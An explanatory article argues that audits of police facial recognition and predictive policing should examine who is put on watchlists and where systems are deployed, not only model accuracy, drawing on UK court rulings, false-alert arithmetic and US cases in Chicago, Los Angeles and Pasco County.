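# Auditing who AI surveillance and search systems target, not only how accurate they are

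## What does it mean to audit the targets rather than the model?

Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and shops use software to find particular people. Some of these systems compare the faces of passers-by with stored photographs. Others search databases of number plates, phone records or social media posts for a name, a plate or a keyword. Many contain a machine learning model, a program trained on examples to make judgements such as whether two photographs show the same face. Models make mistakes, and some make more of them about certain groups of people, so researchers and regulators audit these systems by testing them or inspecting their records, and publish what they find.

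An *accuracy audit* tests how often a model's output is wrong, overall and for each group. A *target audit* reviews whom the operators listed, searched for or watched, on what grounds and with what result. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, software may recognise faces almost perfectly and still lead officers to stop people who have done nothing to deserve it, because somebody put them on the list.

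### The chain from camera to stop

Live facial recognition, which London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) runs mostly from movable cameras, shows the parts of such a system clearly. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), describe it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Cameras capture faces in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for people the police seek. A score above a pre-set level produces an alert, and officers look at the two images and decide what to do. If there is no match, the software deletes the passer-by's data at once. Before the cameras start, officers decide where and when to deploy and draw up a list of people to look for in that operation, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

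Suppose the police park a camera van outside a railway station. A woman walks past, and the system correctly recognises her. She is on the watchlist because she once shared a flat with a man whom detectives suspect of burglary, though nobody suspects her of anything.

| Link in the chain | What happens to the woman | Does an accuracy audit test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Commanders choose her station for the van | No |
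| Target list or query | An officer adds her photograph to the list | No, testers take the list as given |
| Model score | The software rates how alike her face and the photograph are | Yes |
| Threshold | Her score passes the level that the force has set | Yes |
| Human check | An officer compares the two pictures and agrees that they show her | Usually not |
| Action | Officers stop and question her | No |

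The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, audited the accuracy of the software in 2023. According to the Home Office guide, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on a watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by against a list of 10,000 images. At some settings, which the Met and South Wales Police use, the testers found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity.

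The guide explains such tests by sorting people into four groups. "True positives" are people who are "wanted and on a watchlist". "True negatives" are people who are not wanted "and therefore not on a watchlist". None of the groups covers someone who is on the list but should not be. The woman at the station would count as a true positive, and so as a success.

The threshold is a human choice that accuracy audits do cover. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge noted that the Met's ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019 used a threshold of 0.55. Based on the laboratory's findings, that setting would have given worse results for Black people than for White people. The Met now uses at least 0.6.

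The human check helps the woman less than it might seem to. An officer who compares two faces can catch the software's mistakes, but here the match is correct, so a careful officer will confirm it. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is also not enough for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make additional enquiries. Those enquiries might show how weak the grounds are, but by then she is already talking to the police.

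### A false match, a justified match and a groundless one

A *false match* occurs when the system wrongly reports that two records show the same person. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on bail over a suspected assault on Thompson. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted they had the right man. The officers still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

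In a justified match, the system identifies the right person and there are good grounds for the search. One Home Office example is a man wanted for domestic grievous bodily harm. Officers had spent three weeks looking for him by traditional means before he walked past a facial recognition van and they arrested him. A fair audit has to count cases like this as well as the failures.

The woman at the station is a case of *groundless targeting*, in which the system identifies a person correctly but the operators lacked adequate grounds to list or search for them. The BBC's *Woman mistaken for thief after shop face scan alert* describes a similar case. Staff at two shops in Greater Manchester ordered Danielle Horan to leave because her picture was on a shoplifting watchlist, over an allegation that she had stolen about £10 worth of toilet roll. A review later showed that she had paid. The supplier,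 Facewatch, told Horan that it "relies on information submitted by stores". According to Asian Trader, it also said that human error in the store was the cause, not its facial recognition. If so, an accuracy audit of the software would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Whom to list, whom to search for, where to look

Operators of these systems make several choices that the model does not. They choose whom to put on the *target list* (or *watchlist*), the stored set of people or identifiers that the system looks for. They choose what to look up in a *query*, a single search of a database for a person, face, number plate, keyword or description. They also choose the system's *coverage*, the people exposed to it because of where its cameras, patrols or data collection are. *Query-side discretion* is the freedom to choose whom to list, what to search for, and where and when to look.

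"Discretion" has a legal meaning here. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the rules for the force's live facial recognition left too much to individual officers in deciding who could go on the watchlist and where the cameras could go. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the Met's 2024 policy on similar grounds and lost. Holgate and Farbey decided that the scope of the policy was not "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it". The policy confines the cameras to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where specific intelligence points to a particular person. It also names the categories of people officers may put on a watchlist.

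Those categories contain a *listing standard*, the rule for how much evidence operators need before they put someone on a list. For a crime hotspot, police can list people they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" of an offence of a type relevant to that place, among other routes onto the list. For a missing-person hotspot, police list everyone they are seeking as missing, and few people would want a stricter rule. The woman who shared a flat with a suspect would not meet the crime standard, so listing her would break the policy.

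The ruling did not settle whether the names on the lists belong there. The claimants raised no issue of proportionality. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges refused to admit expert reports about the cameras' geographical reach because the reports did not bear on lawfulness. A court can find that a policy properly limits officers' choices without examining the choices they made under it.

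Searches leave different records from lists. Suppose that, before listing the woman, the officer had run a picture of her through a database of custody photographs. Detectives run the same kind of search for good reasons every day. In another Home Office case, police matched CCTV of a man who had tried to attack a woman near a bus stop to a 14-year-old custody photograph, and arrested him within 48 hours. The two searches differ in their reasons, which an auditor can look for in the *query log*, the record of who searched for what, when, and for what stated reason.

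Auditors who read such records often use two figures. The *hit rate* is the share of searches or stops that find what they were meant to find. If the van leads to 20 stops and 15 of them find someone wanted by a court, the hit rate is 75%. The *compliance rate* is the share of reviewed queries that met the written rules. If the rules accept the single word "investigation" as a reason, a log with that word in every entry can reach 100% compliance, but auditors can't tell from it whether the searches were fair or useful.

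Surveillance can harm the people it covers even when it makes no errors. The briefing on live facial recognition in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that where and how much police use the technology can burden marginalised communities even if it has no bias of its own.

### Two cases on the border

A clerk who types the wrong name, attaches the wrong photograph or fails to remove a cancelled warrant has made a mistake rather than exercised discretion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that such errors could cause people to be wrongly flagged under Home Office plans for facial recognition in immigration enforcement (*Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, The Dispute Index, 2026). An accuracy audit of the face-matching software would miss these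 errors because the face does match the record, but a target audit would find them. It makes sense to count them separately from bad decisions, because they call for better record-keeping and a stricter listing standard would not help.

The other borderline case is a model that picks the targets itself. The best-known kind is predictive policing software, which ranks places or people by expected crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* considers another, software that flags "suspicious behaviour" on CCTV. This software learns from clips that people have labelled suspicious, so if the labels reflect racial assumptions, its output may too. An audit that measures accuracy against those same labels would count that output as correct. Auditors therefore have to examine the grounds for the labels as well as the error rate.

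### How AI auditing came to measure error

The best-known method of AI auditing comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of published audits, reports that Face++ had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini checked whether companies had narrowed such gaps. They defined an algorithmic audit as collecting and studying the results of one particular algorithm or model.

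That definition suited the systems they were testing. Software that guesses gender has no watchlist, and outsiders could test it by sending in photographs and recording the answers. A police force's list is much harder for an outsider to test. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, says the audits, along with protesters and the companies' own staff, helped pressure several large companies to stop selling facial recognition in June 2020. Smart also repeats a warning from Raji and colleagues that audits may "normalize tasks that are inherently harmful to certain communities".

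Bandy's review covered 62 audits of algorithms that the public encounters, most of them on websites. Of these, 29 mainly studied distortion, such as search engines skewing what people see, and 21 mainly studied discrimination. Seven looked at misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications, and five at the exploitation of people's content or personal data. Four of the 62 dealt with criminal justice. Error was therefore a small category in the wider field, but nearly all of the audits studied how the algorithm behaved. Bandy excluded 12 studies because they examined something near the algorithm, such as its interface or input data, and did not substantially audit the algorithm itself. A study of how a police force compiles its watchlist would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

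Newer reviews suggest that the focus has widened only a little. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) extends Bandy's work to 176 papers but still covers only online platforms. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures that computing researchers use to judge whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% the output and 16.2% the data or input (a measure can fall into more than one category). Among fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output. The scheme has no separate category for watchlists.

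In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that go beyond the model to the components, people and systems around it. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of these propose a way of auditing rather than apply an existing one, and only two (3.4%) concern facial recognition. Many of the 58 also present a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. The database search ended in November 2024, so later work could change these findings.

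Police reporting has had a similar gap. *Face Recognition* (2024) reviews the Met's account of its early trials, including one in Romford in February 2019 where the cameras detected 10,100 pedestrians and compared them with a list of 1,996 people. The force published the size of the list and the number of matches (13) and arrests (3), but not how much harm the people on the list were linked to.

Some auditors have gone further. Radiya-Dixit built a scorecard from legal and ethical standards in *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), and Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) report that all three British police deployments they scored with it failed. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also audited police forces. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, counts 107 recommendations across five forces in 2026. But Computer Weekly noted that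 the ICO's summary of its 2025 audit work gave no detail on how the forces judge necessity and proportionality when they create watchlists. The public also tends to put accuracy first. In research cited in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police facial recognition, ahead of officer training and safeguards against bias.

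### The claim, and what would count against it

When the National Physical Laboratory published its results in 2023, doctoral researcher Dadge replied in *Facial recognition policing* that accuracy was one issue among many. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports on workshops in which participants traced the harm in all four of their case studies to problem definition and data collection, and concluded that audits of outputs alone miss root causes. Four cases cannot show how common this is elsewhere. For surveillance and search systems, the claim to test is that harm often comes from the choice of targets rather than from model error.

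An auditor can check a single case by asking whether the harm would still have happened with a perfect model, and then with a perfect list. Thompson would have walked past the van undisturbed if the model had been perfect, but a perfect list would not have prevented his stop, because the police had a reason to look for his brother. In Horan's case, a perfect list would have prevented the harm and a perfect model would not. If a van visits the same neighbourhood every week, residents bear the scanning and the stops even with a perfect model and a perfect list, so any harm comes from coverage.

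The claim gains support if, across many cases, independent reviewers of systems that match accurately find many people listed without adequate grounds, or if query logs contain searches with no proper purpose. It loses support if reviewers find that nearly everyone belongs on the list, if the gravest injuries, such as jail, mostly follow false matches, or if harm drops sharply when a force changes its software or threshold but not its list.

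Evidence of model error already exists. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) notes that most accuracy tests use high-quality pictures, which police often lack, and cites at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. The references in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) include a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests.

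In London, by contrast, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, none of which led to an arrest. With so few false alerts, most of any remaining harm there would have to come from the list, the location or the conduct of the stop. The force also reports that over 1,400 of more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 ended in a charge or caution, which is some evidence that the list is well chosen. The statement does not cover people whom officers correctly recognised, stopped and let go, such as the woman at the station.

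Counts of known cases also need care, because a mistaken match is easier to discover than an unjustified listing. A man whom the police mistake for someone else can show his identity card, but someone put on a list without good grounds may never learn why staff or officers keep stopping her. Horan found out only after repeated emails. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that Carlo directs, told the BBC that more than 35 people had complained to it of being wrongly on facial recognition watchlists, but nobody knows what share of all such people that is.

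## How can an accurate system still burden some people more than others?

Each time the system compares a passer-by with a face on the watchlist, it could make a false match. A person's risk therefore depends on how long the list is, who is on it and how often operators put cameras on their street. Operators' choices about the list and the cameras can burden some groups far more than others, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

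### Longer lists and false alerts

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches one face with a photograph of someone else. If the list holds N people, the chance that someone who is not on it sets off a false alert is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Here 1 − f is the chance that a single comparison is correct, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N are correct. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the formula. When f is very small compared with 1/N, the formula's result is close to N × f.

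Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching a passer-by to any one person on a watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, each passer-by has about a 1% chance of a false alert, so 100,000 passers-by produce roughly 1,000 false alerts. With 1,000 people on the list, the same software produces about 100.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that f is the same for all of them. Neither is true of real faces. Some people resemble many others, brothers resemble each other (as Shaun Thompson found at London Bridge), and a list may hold several photographs of one person. If errors cluster in this way, the software flags fewer people than the formula predicts, but it flags some of them repeatedly.

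The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) provides evidence that false alerts can fall repeatedly on the same few people. The testers ran the software on footage of 401 volunteers, most of whom had walked past police cameras about ten times, and compared their faces with 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55, three people accounted for all seven false alerts.

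According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow the formula, and some adjust their scores so that a longer list does not produce more false alerts. NEC, whose software the laboratory tested for the Met in 2022, makes one of the algorithms that do not follow the formula. A long list in London may therefore add fewer false alerts than the formula suggests.

The one-in-a-million rate is also much worse than what police now achieve. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records 21 deployments in January, in which the software compared a total of about 307,000 faces with lists of roughly 17,000 people. With f at one in a million, the formula predicts about 5,200 false alerts, but the force counted two.

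Operators can also raise the threshold, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for. In the National Physical Laboratory test, raising it from 45 to 63 cut false alerts from 1.2% of passes to none, but the share of listed people the software recognised fell from 93.8% to 83.1%.

### Who gets the false alerts

Who is on a watchlist matters as well as how long it is. Face recognition software confuses two people of the same sex or ethnic group more often than two people from different groups, so a group that makes up most of the list also gets most of the false alerts. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) call this the "watchlist imbalance effect" in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*.

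For a woman and a list of women and men, their version of the formula is

1 − (1 − f_same)^W × (1 − f_cross)^M

where W and M are the numbers of women and men on the list, f_same is the false match rate between two women and f_cross is the rate between a woman and a man. Suppose that f_same is one in a million for both sexes and f_cross is one in ten million. If 9,000 of the 10,000 people on the list are women, a female passer-by has about a 0.9% chance of a false alert and a male passer-by about 0.2%. A test that compares faces in pairs would find the software equally accurate for both.

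Drozdowski and colleagues tested the idea with ArcFace, a widely used open-source system, on photographs of about 13,000 people. In paired tests, ArcFace was almost four times as likely to confuse two women as two men. The gap in false alerts grew when women made up most of the list, but men had more false alerts than women when men made up 90% of it. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of false alerts but closely predicted the ratio between the groups.

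Even an accurate system makes some errors, and the people it scans more often face a greater risk of one. NIST calculates a group's expected false alerts by multiplying the number of searches for its members by their chance of an error on each search. From January to August 2026, the Metropolitan Police took its cameras to North End in Croydon 25 times and to Richmond station once. Someone who walked past on every visit to Croydon had 25 times as many chances of a false alert as someone who walked past in Richmond. The force classed both places as crime hotspots, and more crime in Croydon might justify more visits, but innocent shoppers there still face the extra risk.

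Real error counts are hard to interpret. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* describes a Metropolitan Police report in which eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Even with a larger sample, the cause could be the software, the share of Black people on the watchlist or the choice of locations, and an auditor could not tell which from the count alone.

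A long list can also weaken the human check meant to catch mistakes. The experiment in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* imitated an investigation in which police search a database for a suspect's face and show the result to a witness. The 104 students learned a face by sorting photographs, then looked at six pictures one at a time. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced the learned face with the closest lookalike that ArcFace could find. Students wrongly picked the lookalike in 8% of line-ups when the database held 500 images, 9% with 5,000 and 20% with 24,000.

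This happens because a bigger database is more likely to contain someone who looks very like the person police want. The experiment was limited because all the faces were of Black men, the participants were students, and the largest database came from a different release of the photographs. Still, police databases can be far larger than 24,000 images, so the problem could be worse in practice.

### Correct matches without good grounds

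Errors are only part of the burden on a group. To measure all of it, an auditor has to add up false matches, correct matches with good grounds for the listing, and correct matches without them. The number of matches of the last kind, like that of the woman at the station, depends on how many members of the group are on the list, how many of those entries lack grounds, and how often the software recognises a listed person.

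Suppose that cameras see 50,000 people from the east side of a town and 50,000 from the west side. The software produces five false alerts on each side and recognises 90% of the people on a watchlist from each. However, 100 people from the east side are on the watchlist, compared with 20 from the west side, and a fifth of the entries for each side lack adequate grounds.

| | East side | West side |
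|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Listed people among them | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts | 5 | 5 |
| Correct matches with good grounds | 72 | about 14 |
| Correct matches without good grounds | 18 | about 4 |

An accuracy audit would find no difference between the two sides, because both have a false alert rate of about 1 in 10,000 and a match rate of 90%. But 23 people from the east side face an undeserved stop, compared with about nine from the west side.

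Changing the software would hardly help. A higher threshold might remove all the false alerts, but if it cut the match rate from 90% to 80%, the system would still match 16 people from the east side without grounds. A perfect model would match 20 such people, up from 18 now, because it would find everyone on the list, including those who should not be there.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that a fifth of entries are groundless. On the east side, groundless matches outnumber false alerts once more than about 6% of entries lack grounds. On the west side, where few people are on the list, the threshold is about 28%. If the software produced 50 false alerts on each side instead of five, false alerts would outnumber groundless matches on both sides. The calculation also counts every undeserved stop equally, although one may last two minutes and another may lead to detention.

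Nobody can fill in this table for a real town from published police figures. Of the 200 alerts that the Metropolitan Police recorded in January 2026, 112 led to an arrest, 23 to some other outcome and 65 to no action. The force counted at most two of those 65 as false. Some of the rest may have had good grounds. For example, officers may have stopped someone on bail and found that he was keeping to his conditions, or lost sight of a wanted man in the crowd. But any of them could also have come from a groundless watchlist entry, and they outnumber the known false alerts by about 30 to one.

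The example also doesn't explain why more people from the east side are on the list. They may commit more of the crimes that police are looking for, or police may look harder there and so record more crime.

### When small differences in exposure grow large

Some systems search many kinds of data for patterns instead of matching faces. They store facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flag anyone whose data matches records of suspicious activity often enough. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (November 2025), Pollanen studies mathematically how often such a system flags innocent people.

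In the paper's model, the system checks k facts about each person. Each fact has a small chance p of matching a suspicious record by coincidence, and the system flags anyone with at least m matches. An innocent person has k × p matches on average, and the number across people roughly follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 facts about each person, each fact has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. It would flag about 0.02% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of a million. Using the chance of matching 15 particular facts, which is about 3 in 10^35, would greatly underestimate how many innocent people it flags.

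Pollanen then compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, where the system checks 100 facts about each person and flags anyone with three or more matches. Each fact has a 0.5% chance of matching in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. The system flags about 1,400 people in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the heavily watched one, so four times the exposure produces 23 times the false alerts. Residents of the lightly watched neighbourhood average half a match, so they need six times their average to be flagged, while residents of the heavily watched one average two matches and need only one more.

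The paper concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot remove such disparities. That is true of the ratio, but a higher threshold does reduce the number of people affected. If the system required five matches instead of three, the same formula gives about 17 false alerts in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 5,300 in the heavily watched one. The ratio rises to about 300, but the heavily watched neighbourhood has 27,000 fewer false alerts. At ten matches, that neighbourhood has about five false alerts. However, the system would also miss more of the people it is meant to find, which the neighbourhood example does not count.

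The model also assumes that matches are independent, both within one person's data and between people, although someone who lives beside a crime hotspot will match many nearby records at once. Pollanen argues that such links make false alerts more common than the basic model predicts, but gives only a rough estimate of the effect. The model keeps the threshold fixed as data accumulate, whereas operators could change it or give some matches more weight than others. Police would surely change a system that flagged 32% of a neighbourhood, as in the example, because it would be useless to them.

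The paper has no data from a working surveillance system. Its closest test uses US census records of 30,162 people, with 15 indicators such as high income, long working hours and foreign birth. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.7 indicators on average, and Black women matched 1.5. At a threshold of three matches, the men were four times as likely to be flagged as the women, and at seven they were 107 times as likely. This confirms that the arithmetic works on real, correlated data. However, the differences between groups depend on the indicators the paper uses, and police may use quite different ones.

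The result also does not apply directly to live facial recognition, where each scan is a separate search and coincidences do not add up towards a threshold. Scanning a group twice as often therefore roughly doubles its false alerts. False alerts grow steeply in systems that count coincidences, and most steeply when the threshold is well above what most people reach by chance.

### Why an accuracy audit needs to know the list

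The National Physical Laboratory judged whether the Corsight software was "equitable", meaning that any significant difference between groups had to be too small to matter in practice. One test was police guidance that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by. At a threshold of 50, Black women had the highest false alert rate. The software failed with 18,000 images on the list, when their expected rate was about 1 in 375, but passed with 1,800 images, when it was about 1 in 3,700. At a threshold of 55, it passed with either list.

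The testers measured false alerts only against the list of 180,000 images. They divided the results by ten and by a hundred to get the figures for shorter lists, which assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to list size, and some software does not follow that rule. The test list also held about 30,000 images of each sex in each of three ethnic groups. A real watchlist may not be balanced like that, in which case the gaps between groups may differ from those in the test.

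The length of watchlists varies between police forces. The Met's lists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people in 2026. In Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), lists for the city centre held about 9,000, and one for a shopping precinct held 2,734. An accuracy auditor cannot estimate how many false alerts to expect without knowing which list a force will use. Pollanen recommends that audits also measure how exposed each group and area is.

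Auditing who is on a list can also reduce false alerts. Suppose a target audit finds that 2,000 of the 10,000 entries on a list are groundless, and the force removes them. Nobody will then be stopped because of those entries. If the software follows the formula with f at one in a million, the shorter list also cuts false alerts from about 1,000 to about 800 for every 100,000 passers-by, without any change to the model.

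## What did predictive policing show about who is picked?

Two kinds of predictive policing software help police choose targets. A *person-based* system scores people by how likely they are to commit a violent crime or fall victim to one. A *place-based* system marks the streets where it predicts crime in the next few hours. Developers of either kind have to decide what the software should predict, and it can learn only from recorded crimes.

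Some police records begin with a victim reporting a stolen car. Others begin with an officer searching a teenager and finding drugs, and these depend heavily on which teenagers officers search. A system can predict such records very well and still send police to the wrong people, because it was built to predict the wrong thing. The same problem can affect software trained on CCTV clips that people have labelled suspicious. If a system's forecasts don't match the records either, it is inaccurate.

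### Choosing what to predict

An audit of a child protection system shows the difference between the two faults well because the auditors had broad access to the data. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe the audit, which their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020 in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from official sources, including criminal records. Every month it suggests alerts for the children with the top 5% of scores.

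Officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm, but no database records all harm to children, so the developers needed a stand-in. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict that best. Many badly treated children never enter such a programme because places run out, judges decide against it, or the agency never hears of them. The system therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble past cases. It rated citizen children as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrant children lack an identity number and barely appear in the data.

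The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, which means the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later entered a separation programme above one who did not 94% of the time. But at the level that triggers an alert, it flagged only 73% of the children who entered a programme. About 3 children in 1,000 enter one, so among 1,000 children the system would flag 50, of whom about two would enter a programme. Better software could improve those numbers, but it would not help a mistreated child who has never come to the agency's attention, since even a perfect forecast of separations would leave that child out.

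The body that commissioned the audit never released it, and this is the auditors' own account, so outsiders can't check the figures.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's police used predictions about individual people from 2012 to 2019. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the police called the resulting list the Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

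The first version predicted who would become a murder victim, based on whom police had arrested together. If police had arrested Amir with Ben, and Ben was later murdered, Amir had a "first-degree link" to a murder victim. If police had also arrested Carl with Amir, Carl had a "second-degree link". The model counted each person's links over the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before.

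The police planned to list the 20 people with the highest scores in each of the 22 districts, plus everyone at the very top of the scale. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names based on their own intelligence, so the final 426 were not simply the highest scorers. District commanders received the names with almost no guidance. Most told officers to visit the people on the list, or to talk to them if they happened to see them.

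Because some people with similar scores did not make the list, Saunders and colleagues could compare the two groups. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim and gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and score. Over the following year, the listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Three of them were among the city's 405 murder victims. Murders in Chicago fell, but they had been falling before the list began and fell no faster afterwards.

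Officers were 50% more likely to record a contact with people on the list than with similar people who were not on it. Officers did not arrest listed people significantly more often overall, but listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate comes from only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. The data gave no shooting date for four of the nine, so the researchers could not tell whether those shootings came before or after the list.

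The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. If that explains the extra arrests, officers treated a prediction that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect him of shooting somebody else. This may have helped police catch the people who fired the shots, and Saunders and colleagues say it may have improved justice. Victims and offenders in gun crime also overlap a great deal. Still, a more accurate model would only have given officers a better list of future victims to treat as suspects.

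Later versions predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting. The institute reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores in one version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which suggests that the forecasts had become much better. But Chicago's Office of Inspector General, in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), criticised the choice of people to score. The model covered everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, about 400,000 people in July 2018. Someone with a single arrest for a minor traffic offence could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested.

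The scores also counted arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal, and one version counted drug arrests and police-recorded gang membership. The department used the scores to help decide who should receive a "custom notification", which connected people at risk with social services. But under the department's rules, anyone who received one could face harsher charges at their next arrest.

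The inspector general also found problems with accuracy. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some people's records showed crimes dated after their deaths. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had identified only 16.3% as confirmed members.

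The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended.

### Points and home visits in Los Angeles and Pasco County

Los Angeles police scored people by adding up points instead of using a statistical model. Their Chronic Offender Program, part of Operation LASER, which began in 2011, gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the last two years added one point. The department explained this term as a recorded encounter connected with a gun. Analysts in each police area were supposed to list the 12 people with the most points. Officers received these people's details and could seek them out, and further encounters could add points.

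In its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined 637 people in the programme's database and found that 112 had no points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had one violent crime arrest or none, and about half had no arrests for gun crime. The inspectors also visited eight police areas. Five accepted informal suggestions from officers, two did not use the points at all, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. These are clear failures to apply the listing standard, because the programme was meant for violent repeat offenders.

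The ethnic make-up of the list was fairly close to that of arrests for serious violent crime. Black people made up 31% of active entries and 34% of arrests, and Hispanic people made up 53% of entries and 49% of arrests. This comparison can show whether officers added bias when they chose among people already arrested, but not whether the arrests were fair.

The inspectors found less evidence of harm to the people on the list. Most had few contacts with police, and when officers tried to find someone for a parole or probation check, they failed about 70% of the time. Only one complaint and one use of force appeared connected to the programme. However, the records were so poor that the inspectors could not tell whether about half of the logged activity was related to it. The department suspended the programme in August 2018, during the review.

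In Pasco County, Florida, the visits were much more intrusive. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), a Tampa Bay Times investigation, found that the sheriff's office gave people points for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised a person's score, even if they were a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, and analysts picked about 100 "prolific offenders" from it by hand. The office also named other targets, but its manual gave no criteria for choosing them.

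In five years the list included almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks. They went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old with one arrest, at least 21 times in about four months. The sheriff's office said it had chosen him because of his "criminal network and associations". It also said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. Deputies also targeted relatives who were not on the list. They fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her yard.

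The sheriff's office said the programme reduced bias by using objective data, and pointed to a fall in burglaries and thefts. Property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. McGrory and Bedi found no apparent racial skew in the list. Two of the 21 families they interviewed had no complaints and appreciated the deputies' help with their children, but most of the others found the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

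One deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison", according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, which represented the families who sued. In December 2024, on the eve of the trial, the sheriff agreed to a six-figure settlement and promised never to restart the programme. He also admitted that the checks had violated the families' constitutional rights by going beyond what any visitor may do at someone's door, interfering with family relationships, and restricting people's liberty without due process.

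The admissions concern what deputies did at people's homes, not how analysts chose the names. A more accurate forecast of who would commit burglary would not have stopped the visits or the pressure on relatives. The sheriff's office told Reason that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" (*Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024). Outsiders had also struggled to examine the programme. Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida law firm, won an appeal ruling that the office had broken state law by withholding documents about it.

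### Where place-based systems send patrols

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was the best-known place-based system. It used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark small boxes on a map for officers to patrol, and it held no information about individuals. But officers meet whoever is in the boxes, so the choice of what to predict affects who comes under suspicion.

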